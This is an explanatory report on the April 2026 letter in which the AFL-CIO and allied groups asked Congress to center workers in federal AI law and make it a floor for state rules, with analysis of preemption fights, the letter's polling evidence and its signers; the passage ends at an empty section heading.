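# The April 2026 letter from the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups asking Congress to protect workers in AI law

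## Why the letter was sent in April 2026

On April 28, 2026, 40 American labor, civil rights, research and advocacy organizations sent a letter to the US Congress about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work. They asked Congress to put workers at the center of any federal AI law and to make that law a minimum that states could exceed. The Economic Policy Institute, We Build Progress, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Workshop led the effort. Two more groups, the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America, had signed by May 7, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), which includes the letter's full text.

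The best-known signer is the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. Elletson (2026), in *Unions Ask Congress To Enact Worker-Friendly AI Legislation*, described the letter as coming from "the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups", although the federation's technology arm, not the federation itself, was one of the four leads. In April 2026 the AFL-CIO had 65 member unions representing nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). Some of those workers live abroad. All US unions, including those outside the federation, had about 14.7 million members in 2025, or 10% of wage and salary workers, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler to discuss AI and the future of work*.

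The AFL-CIO is a federation that unions join voluntarily. It has little authority over their affairs beyond a few cases, such as expelling a union for corruption or settling disputes over which union may organize which workers, as VCU Libraries' *AFL-CIO* explains. Its president therefore cannot order a member union to strike over AI or to bargain for a particular AI clause, but the federation can lobby, publish research and coordinate. According to the AFL-CIO, Liz Shuler has been president since 2021 and that year created the Tech Institute, which works with unions, universities, governments and employers on how new technology affects jobs.

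The Economic Policy Institute is a nonprofit think tank that studies how economic trends and policies affect working people. In 2024, foundations supplied 78% of its funding and labor unions 12%, according to its *Describing EPI*. Its ties to unions are closer than those figures suggest. Shuler chairs the institute's board, and the presidents of several unions that signed the letter sit on it, including those of the Service Employees International Union and the American Federation of Teachers. Pronita Gupta of Workshop is also a member, according to the institute's *Board of Directors*. Through Shuler and Gupta, the board connects three of the four lead organizations.

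### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Much of the argument around the letter is about who gets to regulate AI, the federal government or the states. The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), Congress can preempt state law explicitly, in a statute's text, or implicitly, when the statute's structure and purpose show that Congress meant to.

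Congress can write a federal law as a floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which is a standard they may not exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, also uses these terms.

The minimum wage is a familiar example of a floor. The federal rate is $7.25 an hour, and a worker covered by both a federal and a state minimum gets the higher of the two, as the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* explains. The District of Columbia raised its minimum to $17.95 in July 2025, according to LawInfo's *State and Federal Minimum Wage Laws*, and employers there must pay it. If Congress had made $7.25 a ceiling on local minimums, the District's law would have no force and employers there could legally pay $7.25.

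In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which is more drastic than a ceiling. A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing such laws for a set number of years, and it need not come with a federal standard. The equivalent for wages would be striking down the District's $17.95 minimum wage without ever having enacted the federal minimum of $7.25.

### A roadmap and no law

Congress had already spent a good deal of time on AI before the letter was sent. In the fall of 2023, a bipartisan group of four senators, Chuck Schumer (then majority leader), Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, held nine forums on AI, including one on the workforce. More than 150 experts took part across the series. On May 15, 2024, the senators released a 31-page policy roadmap (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

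The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group gave workers about a page and a half of its report. It encouraged developers and employers to consult unions, among others, as they build and deploy AI. It also encouraged legislation on retraining and wanted Congress to look for ways to combat "disruptive workforce displacement". It spoke well of a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how many jobs automation destroys and creates. The workforce chapter does not mention employers who monitor staff with software or let software decide whom to fire, the practices unions complain about most. The senators were much more definite about public investment, and wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year.

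The roadmap was a list of suggestions for Senate committees, and the committees did not turn it into a general AI law. The signers of the April 2026 letter complained that, nearly two years later, the Senate had "yet to consider comprehensive legislation". Congress did pass some narrower measures on AI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened inside the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. A proposal that might not pass alone has a better chance inside a large bill that Congress is determined to finish. Supporters of preemption tried to pass it this way twice in 2025.

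### The 99–1 vote

They first used the Republican budget bill of that summer, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate version contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to opponents, it made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving their share of a $42 billion federal program for expanding broadband access. That description comes from *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release about the work of the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. The release also lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among those who fought the provision.

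Unions also opposed the moratorium. On June 18, 2025, the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other unions and union bodies wrote to senators that every state had introduced legislation or regulations on AI and related software, that around 40 had passed laws, and that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing nearly all of it. They wrote that secret algorithms were setting nurses' schedules and patient assignments, and that warehouse workers were being watched even in the bathroom. They also argued that nobody could predict what AI systems would do to people in the next year, let alone over ten years, an argument about time that reappears in the 2026 letter.

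By the end of June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, had proposed a compromise that cut the ten years to five. Jody Calemine (2025), the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, wrote to senators on June 30 that the shorter version was worse in one respect. It would also have blocked people from using the common law (the body of judge-made rules under which someone can sue for negligence or fraud) against AI abuses wherever a suit put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. Even workers in states with no AI statute would therefore have lost some of their ability to sue. Calemine asked senators to remove the whole provision.

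Blackburn abandoned the compromise that Monday night and joined Cantwell in sponsoring the amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, and President Trump signed the budget bill, without the moratorium, on July 4, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported that Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after the deal with Blackburn collapsed, and that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Blackburn's stated reason was also narrower than the unions' reasons. She said Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's online safety and privacy. A senator who objected only to blocking state laws without replacing them could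 still vote later for a federal AI law that barred stricter state rules, if the federal rules seemed good enough. The unions had won the vote on the moratorium, but the Senate had not decided how much room a federal law with its own AI rules should leave the states.

### The defense bill and the turn to the White House

The second attempt came in November. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a drive to put preemption of some state AI laws into the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On November 20, the day that story ran, Shuler wrote to House members for the AFL-CIO (2025), urging them to keep any such provision out. She called it outrageous that technology companies wanted to reopen the question only months after a 99–1 vote. She also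 cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The poll is decent evidence that the public wants rules, but it does not show whether people want them from their state or from Washington, which was the point at issue in the defense bill.

Scalise conceded on December 2 that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final text left preemption out. Opposition within Trump's own party was a major reason for the difficulty. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) listed prominent MAGA figures, state lawmakers, attorneys general and members of Congress as critics of the plan, even though Trump had publicly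 backed it.

The same article reported that the White House was reviving a draft executive order that would have the attorney general set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and attach conditions to federal grants. Such an order is weaker than a statute because a president cannot repeal a state's law. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later in December, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that called for Congress to preempt state laws that burden AI companies, according to HR Dive.

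The March proposal best explains the letter's timing. Preemption was back before Congress, this time as part of a plan for federal legislation, and simply opposing it was no longer enough. In their 2025 letters, the unions had mainly asked lawmakers to leave preemption out of a bill. Now they and their allies also had to describe the federal law they would accept. House Democrats had also formed a commission on AI in December, which gave the signers a new audience, and they addressed part of the letter to it.

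### Shuler's speech and the midterm elections

The AFL-CIO had been building up to the letter publicly for some months. It published a set of principles on AI and work in the fall of 2025. On March 26, 2026, it held a "Workers First AI Summit" for workers, lawmakers, academics and some corporate representatives, which it described in *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026). On April 16, Shuler and the leaders of many of the country's biggest unions appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at a press conference, where she called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

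On the day the letter was sent, Shuler spoke at the National Press Club in Washington. She called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. She said unions were "anti-greed" and had nothing against technology as such. She wanted AI to assist workers rather than replace them. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 7% of US workers could lose their jobs to AI within ten years.

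Most of Shuler's other numbers came from an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers. About half said their employers already used AI. Some 94% thought employers should tell workers when AI is monitoring them, but only 7% said their employer had done so, a difference Shuler called a "10-to-1 gap". The gap is hard to interpret because some of the other 93% presumably work in places where no AI monitors anyone, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how many employers hide monitoring.

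The reports also differ on what her 95% figure measures. The Press Club reported it as the share of workers who said AI should not be used for hiring, firing or setting pay, while Broadband Breakfast reported it as the share who said a human should make those decisions. A law based on the first wording would bar AI from those decisions altogether. A law based on the second would be much milder, because a manager could still read a program's recommendation before deciding.

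Shuler's most serious example needs similar care. The Press Club reported her as saying that an Amazon worker with back pain was refused a transfer because of an algorithm and then died on the job, and that co-workers had to work around the body. Broadband Breakfast reported that an AI system told a worker who felt ill to keep working or risk dismissal, and that the worker died. The two reports may describe the same case or separate ones. Neither gives a name, a date or an investigator's finding, so the story is better evidence of unions' fears about automated management than of the cause of any death.

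Shuler promised to hold both parties to account, saying, "We don't care if you're Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump." In 2025 Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from letting software fire people without human oversight. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes a press conference in Sacramento where Shuler and other labor leaders insisted that any candidate who wants working people's support must back limits on AI.

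The federation planned to apply that test first in the congressional elections of November 2026. *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says* (Ryan, 2026) reported the plan on the day of the speech. Shuler also looked ahead to the 2028 presidential race. She said unions would keep seeking protections through bargaining, and through strikes where necessary, until Congress acted. In late October, she was still calling AI the greatest threat to jobs and Trump still disagreed, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), from the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden.

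## What the letter asks for and the evidence it gives

The letter is about 600 words long without its signatures. About half of it is warnings and complaints, with the requests scattered among them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* gives the letter with its original 40 signatories, and the text is the same as in the later version with 42.

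The signers begin by saying that employers have harmed workers with "algorithmic or automated systems" for years and that AI is now making the risks worse. They list four dangers: weaker workers' rights, discrimination, violations of privacy and damage to families' economic stability. They don't give examples or cite any employer or study. Examples were available, since the unions' June 2025 letter to senators had included some about nurses and warehouse workers.

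The signers next complain that the Senate has been slow, which leads to their first request, that Congress act now. They set no deadline. They then praise members of Congress who have introduced bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data. Their second request is that any broader federal reform also "center" the effects of AI on workers.

The third request applies only to the House Democratic AI commission. The signers want it to prioritize the recommendations of members who know about labor protections and AI's effect on the economy, but don't name them. Democrats were in the minority in the House, so the commission could influence what the party proposed but could not pass a bill.

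The signers then accuse the Trump administration of "corporate capture". They say the December executive order tried to stop states from protecting residents while offering no federal alternative, and that the March framework would sharply limit what states can do. They also say, without giving a source, that the AI industry and its allies spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 lobbying against state laws. They do not complain that the March framework left out protections against discrimination at work, although this is closer to the letter's subject and Weykamp (2026) had reported it in *Punching In* three weeks earlier.

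The other three requests, near the end, are about how the law should be designed. The letter asks Congress to set a national baseline, because some states have done nothing. (By the unions' own count in 2025, about ten states had passed no AI law.) It also asks that states be allowed to exceed that baseline, and that the law not be so narrow or rigid that it fails to keep up with new risks.

The signers use the last of these requests to support the one before it. They argue that a fixed national standard will soon be out of date, leaving workers exposed to tools nobody foresaw when Congress wrote it. If states may go further, they can respond without waiting for Congress. This is a good argument against a ceiling that only Congress can change, but a weaker one against a ceiling that a federal agency could revise every year or two, which might also keep up. The signers don't discuss that option.

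### What the signers left open

The letter names no bill for Congress to pass and offers no statutory text. It sets no thresholds for whom a law would cover and when, such as how large an employer must be or how much a program must influence a firing before the worker is owed an explanation. It does not define AI, choose an agency to enforce the rules, or say whether workers could sue. More surprisingly, the body of the letter never mentions unions or collective bargaining, even though a labor federation helped organize it.

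The letter is probably vague because the coalition is so large. The signers include a consumer federation, a church's media ministry, an association of voice actors and several large unions. They can all agree that workers should be at the center of AI law without agreeing on details such as whether an employer may let software rank job applicants. A detailed bill would have forced them to settle such questions, and some might have dropped out.

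The letter gives no way to tell for certain whether Congress has met its request. Suppose Congress passed a law that made employers tell workers about AI monitoring, gave workers no other protection and left states free to do more. A supporter could say that the law centered workers, since work was its only subject. A union could answer that notice doesn't help much if workers can't refuse the monitoring or appeal decisions based on it.

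The request for a floor is easier to check, because a bill's text either blocks stricter state laws or leaves them in force. But a bill might block state rules on how companies build AI models and leave state employment law alone. Read literally, the letter opposes such a bill, since it asks that federal legislation in general be a floor. A signer who cares mainly about the workplace might still accept it. The letter also doesn't say whether a federal law that has decent worker protections but blocks stricter state laws would be better or worse than no federal law, which is the choice Congress may face.

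An update on the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's work suggests that the request to reject preemption mattered most to the organizers. About a week after the letter was delivered, The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* described it as urging Congress to reject the administration's push for preemption. The update did not mention that the letter also asked Congress to pass a law setting a national baseline. It quoted the letter's list of dangers as though the signers had been explaining why states need the power to regulate, but in the letter that list comes in the opening paragraph and is about employers.

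### The AFL-CIO's more detailed list

The AFL-CIO had already published a document much more specific than the letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Dated October 15, 2025, it is a four-page statement of principles with eight priorities, intended for employers as well as legislators. The table compares its main demands with their closest equivalents in the letter.

| Priority in the principles | Main demands | Closest match in the letter |
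|---|---|---|
| Labor rights and bargaining | Employers negotiate over new technology with unions and give advance notice of job cuts; displaced workers get income support and retraining | A complaint that employers have too much power in the labor market |
| Limits on harmful uses at work | Opt-in consent to data collection, human review of automated decisions, a right to appeal, testing before and during use, whistleblower protection | Warnings about rights and privacy; praise for bills on surveillance |
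| Copyright and likeness | Consent and payment before companies train AI on creative work | None |
| Training | Joint labor-management programs, including registered apprenticeships | None |
| Worker voice in research | A role for workers and unions in publicly funded AI research | None |
| Transparency and accountability | Plain explanations, a right to override AI without retaliation, legal liability with significant financial penalties | A general call for "guardrails" |
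| Government purchasing | Agencies negotiate with unions before they adopt AI tools that affect work | None |
| Civil rights and democracy | A bar on discriminatory systems; serious consequences for using technology to undermine democracy | A warning about discrimination; praise for civil rights bills |

The letter has no counterpart to four of the eight priorities, and on most of the others it contains only a warning or some praise. The difference is clearest for decisions about hiring, firing, discipline, pay and scheduling, where the AFL-CIO wants a human to review what the software decides and workers to have a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. This position is closer to Broadband Breakfast's version of Shuler's 95% figure than to the National Press Club's. The principles do not ask for a general ban on such software, but they would bar systems that discriminate.

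The principles are much less detailed than a bill. They ask for "proper" advance notice of job cuts without giving a number of days, and for significant penalties without giving an amount. A congressional aide could use them as headings for a bill, but would have to decide nearly every detail that an employer's lawyer might later dispute.

Unlike the October principles, the letter also mentions preemption, asks for a federal minimum, and covers labor market data. The principles came out five months before the White House's March framework.

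At the AFL-CIO's March summit, Weykamp reported, Shuler said employers must not watch workers in the bathroom, take their data without consent or "fire us by app". The letter the federation signed a month later contains none of these demands. It also doesn't mention unauthorized AI copies of people's voice or likeness, though even the White House asked Congress in its framework to protect people from them. Weykamp called that protection a key priority for entertainment and writers' unions, and the National Association of Voice Actors and the Writers Guild of America West both signed the letter.

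### Where the letter's polling figures come from

Apart from the lobbying claim, the letter's only numerical evidence is four poll percentages. The signers wrote that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favor "maintaining existing rules for AI security", and that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans favor new regulations to protect society. They didn't name a pollster, but both pairs of figures exactly match published surveys.

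The first pair comes from a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. Shuler took the 80% figure in the AFL-CIO's November 2025 letter to House members from the same survey. Gallup questioned 3,128 US adults online in April and May 2025, according to Uchida (2025), in *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*. Besides the option that 80% chose, respondents could choose to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. Only 9% chose this, and 11% were unsure, according to Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

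The letter's paraphrase is fair about which way people leaned, but its wording is loose. It leaves out the trade-off, which undersells the result, since people usually support rules less when a question mentions a downside. It also shortens "AI safety and data security" to "AI security", which could mean something else, such as protecting AI systems from hackers. The word "existing" is a bigger problem. Vigers and Lall point out that the survey didn't cover which rules people wanted to keep, and in the spring of 2025 the United States had no general federal AI law to maintain. The survey was also a year old when the signers called it "recent", and Gallup had finished it before the Senate voted on the moratorium.

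The AFL-CIO had earlier described the same Gallup survey less carefully. It reported support for maintaining rules as support for "strong rules", both when it launched its principles and in an email to supporters. The letter's wording is closer to what Gallup asked.

The second pair comes from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report from the polling project Navigator Research. The polling firm Global Strategy Group surveyed 1,000 registered voters online from December 4 to 8, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Overall, 60% said there should be more regulation of AI to limit its potential negative impact on society. The letter reports this accurately but omits independents, whose support was lower at 52%.

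Navigator is less neutral than Gallup. Its stated purpose includes giving guidance to "allies" as well as elected leaders and the press, and its advisory committee includes people from several progressive organizations. The page with the AI results lists Mike Podhorzer of the AFL-CIO as a member. That affiliation may be out of date, because Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025), drawn from the same survey, gives Podhorzer's name without an employer. The link doesn't make the numbers wrong, and independent polls have found similar or higher support for regulation. But the signers gave Congress the figures without a source, and a Republican office might have wanted to know where they came from.

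Navigator Research also found that only 7% of voters included AI when asked to choose the five most important issues for the president and Congress, compared with 44% for jobs and the economy. Voters who want more regulation may therefore not punish a member of Congress who fails to deliver it. Unions may also do better to talk about AI as a jobs issue, which is more or less what the letter does.

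The larger weakness is that the polls support only part of the signers' claim. Just after describing the industry's efforts to prevent state lawmaking and its push for deregulation, the signers wrote "This is not what the public wants" and then cited the polls. The polls are good evidence that most people don't want deregulation. But neither the Navigator result nor Gallup's shows which level of government people want to write the rules, and neither is about employers or jobs.

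Common Sense Media's 2025 *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* did deal with state laws. It found that voters, including Republicans, opposed the moratorium on them in that summer's budget bill. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of media, and much of the poll was about sexualized AI content and social media, so respondents may have been thinking more about their children than their employers. The poll was still more relevant than either survey the signers chose.

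### The AFL-CIO's poll and independent polls

The AFL-CIO had newer figures about work, and Shuler quoted some of them on the day the letter went out. The federation sponsored this research and worked on it with the pollsters David Binder Research and Data for Progress. The School Leader reports that in the Data for Progress poll of voters, 85% agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, 79% wanted no AI without meaningful human oversight, 78% said workers should share in the profits AI creates, and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it.

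*New Polling*, the AFL-CIO's press release on the research, has a stronger headline, that more than nine in ten people favor the federation's AI program. It also reports that more than three in four workers support every protection in the survey, and that transparency, oversight and worker voice each get more than 72% agreement. The release draws on both organizations' surveys without always separating them, which may be why the numbers don't fit together well. It adds to Shuler's 7% figure on AI monitoring by reporting that 70% of workers said their employer had not disclosed any, though some of those employers may have had none to disclose.

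These polls are about their sponsor's own program, and they mostly measure agreement with statements that are hard to oppose. Few people would say that workers should not know when software is monitoring them. A harder question would mention a drawback, such as higher prices or slower hiring, as Gallup's did. Wording can also matter a great deal. *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it.

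Independent polls from early 2026 still support the letter's general claim about the public. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, and 75% wanted more regulation of AI, most of them "much more". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a February and March survey of 1,330 adults, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center used a probability-based panel, recruited at random, so its sample is more trustworthy than Navigator's, which came from people who had volunteered to take surveys.

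How far the parties agree depends on the question. A Vanderbilt University poll found Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to favor regulating AI (61% to 56%), according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). In the Annenberg survey, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little (77% to 53%). The letter's phrase "bipartisan consensus" is reasonable if it means a majority in each party, but too strong if it means the parties feel equally strongly. The 53% is a slim majority for a Republican member of Congress who is deciding whether to defy the White House.

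The signers did not use the best independent evidence for a letter about workers, which was polling on jobs. In late January 2026 the pollster Ipsos found that 72% of Americans agreed the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, up from 43% in April 2023, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs. The Ipsos result is especially useful because it shows how answers to the same question changed over nearly three years. It doesn't show what kind of action people want, which could be anything from retraining to a ban on some uses of AI.

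Polls after April found continued public interest in regulating AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported in late May that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated its survey in June and July and found that demand for regulation had held steady.

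Annenberg's first survey also found that 52% of respondents wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead on regulation, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. That figure fits the letter's request for a national baseline, but supporters of preemption could also cite it as a reason to have one set of rules for the whole country. Someone who wants the federal government to lead may still want their own state to be able to add to the federal rules.

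## Who signed and which unions are missing

Two groups signed after Congress had received the letter: the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Oxfam America, an anti-poverty charity. News reports from the first week therefore list 40 signers, while the Economic Policy Institute's updated page lists 42.

Elletson probably singled out the AFL-CIO because it comes first in the alphabetical list of 40 signers and readers were most likely to recognize its name. The western New York labor news site WNYLaborToday.com instead credited the Economic Policy Institute in *40 Organizations* (2026), an item that came from the institute.

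The table sorts all 42 signers by type. Several would fit in more than one row.

| Type | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Unions and union bodies | 9 | AFL-CIO; AFL-CIO Tech Institute; American Federation of Teachers (AFT); American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME); California School Employees Association; Communications Workers of America (CWA); Service Employees International Union (SEIU); United Food and Commercial Workers; Writers Guild of America West |
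| Worker advocacy | 9 | Workshop; Jobs With Justice; National Employment Law Project; National Domestic Workers Alliance; Care in Action; National Employment Lawyers Association; National Institute for Workers' Rights; National Black Worker Center; National Association of Voice Actors |
| Economic policy and general advocacy | 5 | Center for Oil & Gas Organizing; The Century Foundation; Economic Policy Institute; Oxfam America; We Build Progress |
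| Consumer and technology policy | 5 | Center for Democracy & Technology; Consumer Federation of America; Data & Society; Public Citizen; TechTonic Justice |
| Civil rights and women's rights | 4 | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; National Action Network; National Partnership for Women & Families; National Women's Law Center |
| State and local groups | 4 | California Initiative for Technology and Democracy; Legal Aid Justice Center; Louisiana Progress; Working Partnerships USA |
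| AI safety | 3 | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Encode AI; Future of Life Institute |
| Faith and investor groups | 3 | Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility; Open MIC; United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry |

Unions and worker advocates make up 18 of the 42 signers, so most are not labor organizations. WNYLaborToday.com also lists nine labor signers, but it includes the voice actors' association, which does not bargain contracts, and leaves out the California School Employees Association, which does.

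Slightly fewer than 42 independent organizations signed the letter, because some signers are affiliated with each other. The AFL-CIO signed alongside its Tech Institute, the National Domestic Workers Alliance alongside its sister group Care in Action, and the National Employment Lawyers Association alongside the institute it founded.

### The four lead organizations

The Economic Policy Institute is the best known of the four after the AFL-CIO's own arm. We Build Progress is less well known, partly because it changed its name. It used to be the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center, named after the caucus of left-leaning Democrats in Congress, according to *Pro-worker AI Advocacy Organizations*, CWA's list of allies for its members. CWA says the group runs a working group on AI and lobbies on federal legislation.

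Its worker power director, Sara Steffens, served two terms as CWA's secretary-treasurer. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, submitted in writing to a House labor subcommittee, she described her job as building coalitions on labor and AI policy. The testimony is more specific than the letter. She wanted Congress to stop the sale of workers' private information to data brokers, make employers disclose their monitoring software and its purpose, and leave states free to act in the meantime.

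Workshop helps worker groups turn their ideas into proposals that a president or federal agency could carry out without Congress. It began in July 2020 and relies on people who held posts under Presidents Obama and Biden, according to Idealist's *Workshop*. Legally, it is a project of Community Change, a national organization that works with low-income people. Its allies had little prospect of winning executive action under Trump, which may be why Workshop turned to Congress.

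The AFL-CIO Tech Institute had a new executive director, Lauren McFerran, when the letter went out. Smith (2026) reported her appointment in February in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*. McFerran used to chair the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects private-sector workers' right to organize.

Some of these groups had worked together before. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* presents a joint project with the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center, the National Employment Law Project and the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank. All but the Center for American Progress signed the letter. The partners argued that AI had exposed problems, such as discrimination and arbitrary firing, that employers had been causing for decades through other technology and ordinary management.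 The letter opens with much the same argument.

### What the signers want from AI law

The unions want both rules about AI and the power to bargain over it. Public employees have an extra concern because the government that employs them also writes the rules. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), which delegates adopted at the federation's June convention, asks governments not to let AI decide people's rights and not to use AI as an excuse to eliminate jobs.

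Worker advocacy groups mostly speak for people who have no union contract. For example, federal labor law doesn't give domestic workers a right to bargain collectively, so a statute might help most of them where a union agreement won't. Employment lawyers, who represent workers in court, need to find out how an employer's software reached its result. The civil rights and women's groups worry mainly about discrimination, especially in hiring. The Center for Democracy & Technology also works on hiring and tracks state bills, according to CWA.

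Working Partnerships USA, a group based in Silicon Valley, wants workers and communities to lead decisions about how public and private employers adopt AI. It also lists surveillance and job insecurity among its concerns. Preemption would take away its chance to win stronger rules in its own state. The investor groups apply pressure another way, by organizing shareholders to question companies about their conduct.

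The AI safety groups have the least obvious connection to labor. The Future of Life Institute, for example, is known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. But the safety groups have a good reason to join a labor coalition, because a broad federal ceiling could override state laws on dangerous AI models along with state laws on AI at work.

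### The unions that did not sign

Besides the AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute, seven unions signed. Their members mostly teach, work for governments, care for patients, staff shops and call centers, or write for film and television. SEIU had only recently rejoined the federation after more than two decades, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO's 30th Constitutional Convention kicked off in Minneapolis*. The AFL-CIO had 65 member unions, so at least 58 did not sign in their own names, including all of the building trades unions.

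A union that didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily oppose it. The AFL-CIO signed as a federation, and its member unions could reasonably have thought that was enough. The presidents of four unions that didn't sign sit on the Economic Policy Institute's board: the United Auto Workers, the Steelworkers, the Machinists, and the National Education Association, a teachers' union outside the federation. It seems unlikely that all four disagreed with the institute they help govern.

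Two other unions that did not sign want tougher rules than the letter asks for. National Nurses United has endorsed a halt to data center construction. The Teamsters, who are outside the AFL-CIO, want to keep autonomous trucks and robotaxis off the road unless a human safety operator is on board (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). They persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring human drivers in self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it twice, Tech Policy Press reported.

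### What the building trades gain from AI

The building trades' absence needs the most explanation because they have a financial stake in the AI boom. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada. On March 11, 2026, seven weeks before the letter, NABTU (2026) announced a partnership in which OpenAI promised to support TradesFutures, a nonprofit that prepares people for union apprenticeships through more than 270 programs in 34 states. The announcement does not include a dollar amount or a number of jobs.

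Besides training, OpenAI and NABTU agreed to work together on policy and on "project entitlement", the approvals a developer needs before building. Construction unions can help technology companies with these approvals, since members may speak for a project at a city council meeting where most other speakers oppose it. NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law that companies value how the unions engage a community as well as their craft (*Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, 2026).

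Microsoft's *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026) announced an expanded partnership with NABTU a week before the letter. National unions also negotiated labor agreements for an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Michigan and for the "Project Blue" data centers in Arizona, according to Fortune (2026). Unions fought a proposed data center moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and an Illinois proposal that would have made data centers supply their own energy.

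Data centers matter more to the building trades than their 2.3% share of US construction spending, reported by Bloomberg Law, suggests. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, notes that without them, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. In July they accounted for all of the month's growth in nonresidential construction. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which builds data centers in Northern Virginia, has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. Construction workers move from project to project, and when there isn't a next one they live on unemployment benefits until those run out.

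The trades had a reason to avoid annoying AI companies, but that may not be why they didn't sign. The letter doesn't mention data centers, and a law against firing workers by algorithm wouldn't stop anyone from building them. The AFT signed even though it has a program with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers in AI.

The program has critics within labor. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reported that some members and activists object to union leaders' ties with AI companies. In the version republished by The Real News Network, Lois Weiner, an author and teacher union activist, argues that using AI speeds up the privatization of public services. Bahat, who supports the program, hopes that a good way of training teachers to use AI could serve as a model for other occupations. The two disagree about whether unions should help spread the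 technology at all, which is a separate question from how Congress should regulate it.

### The dispute over data centers

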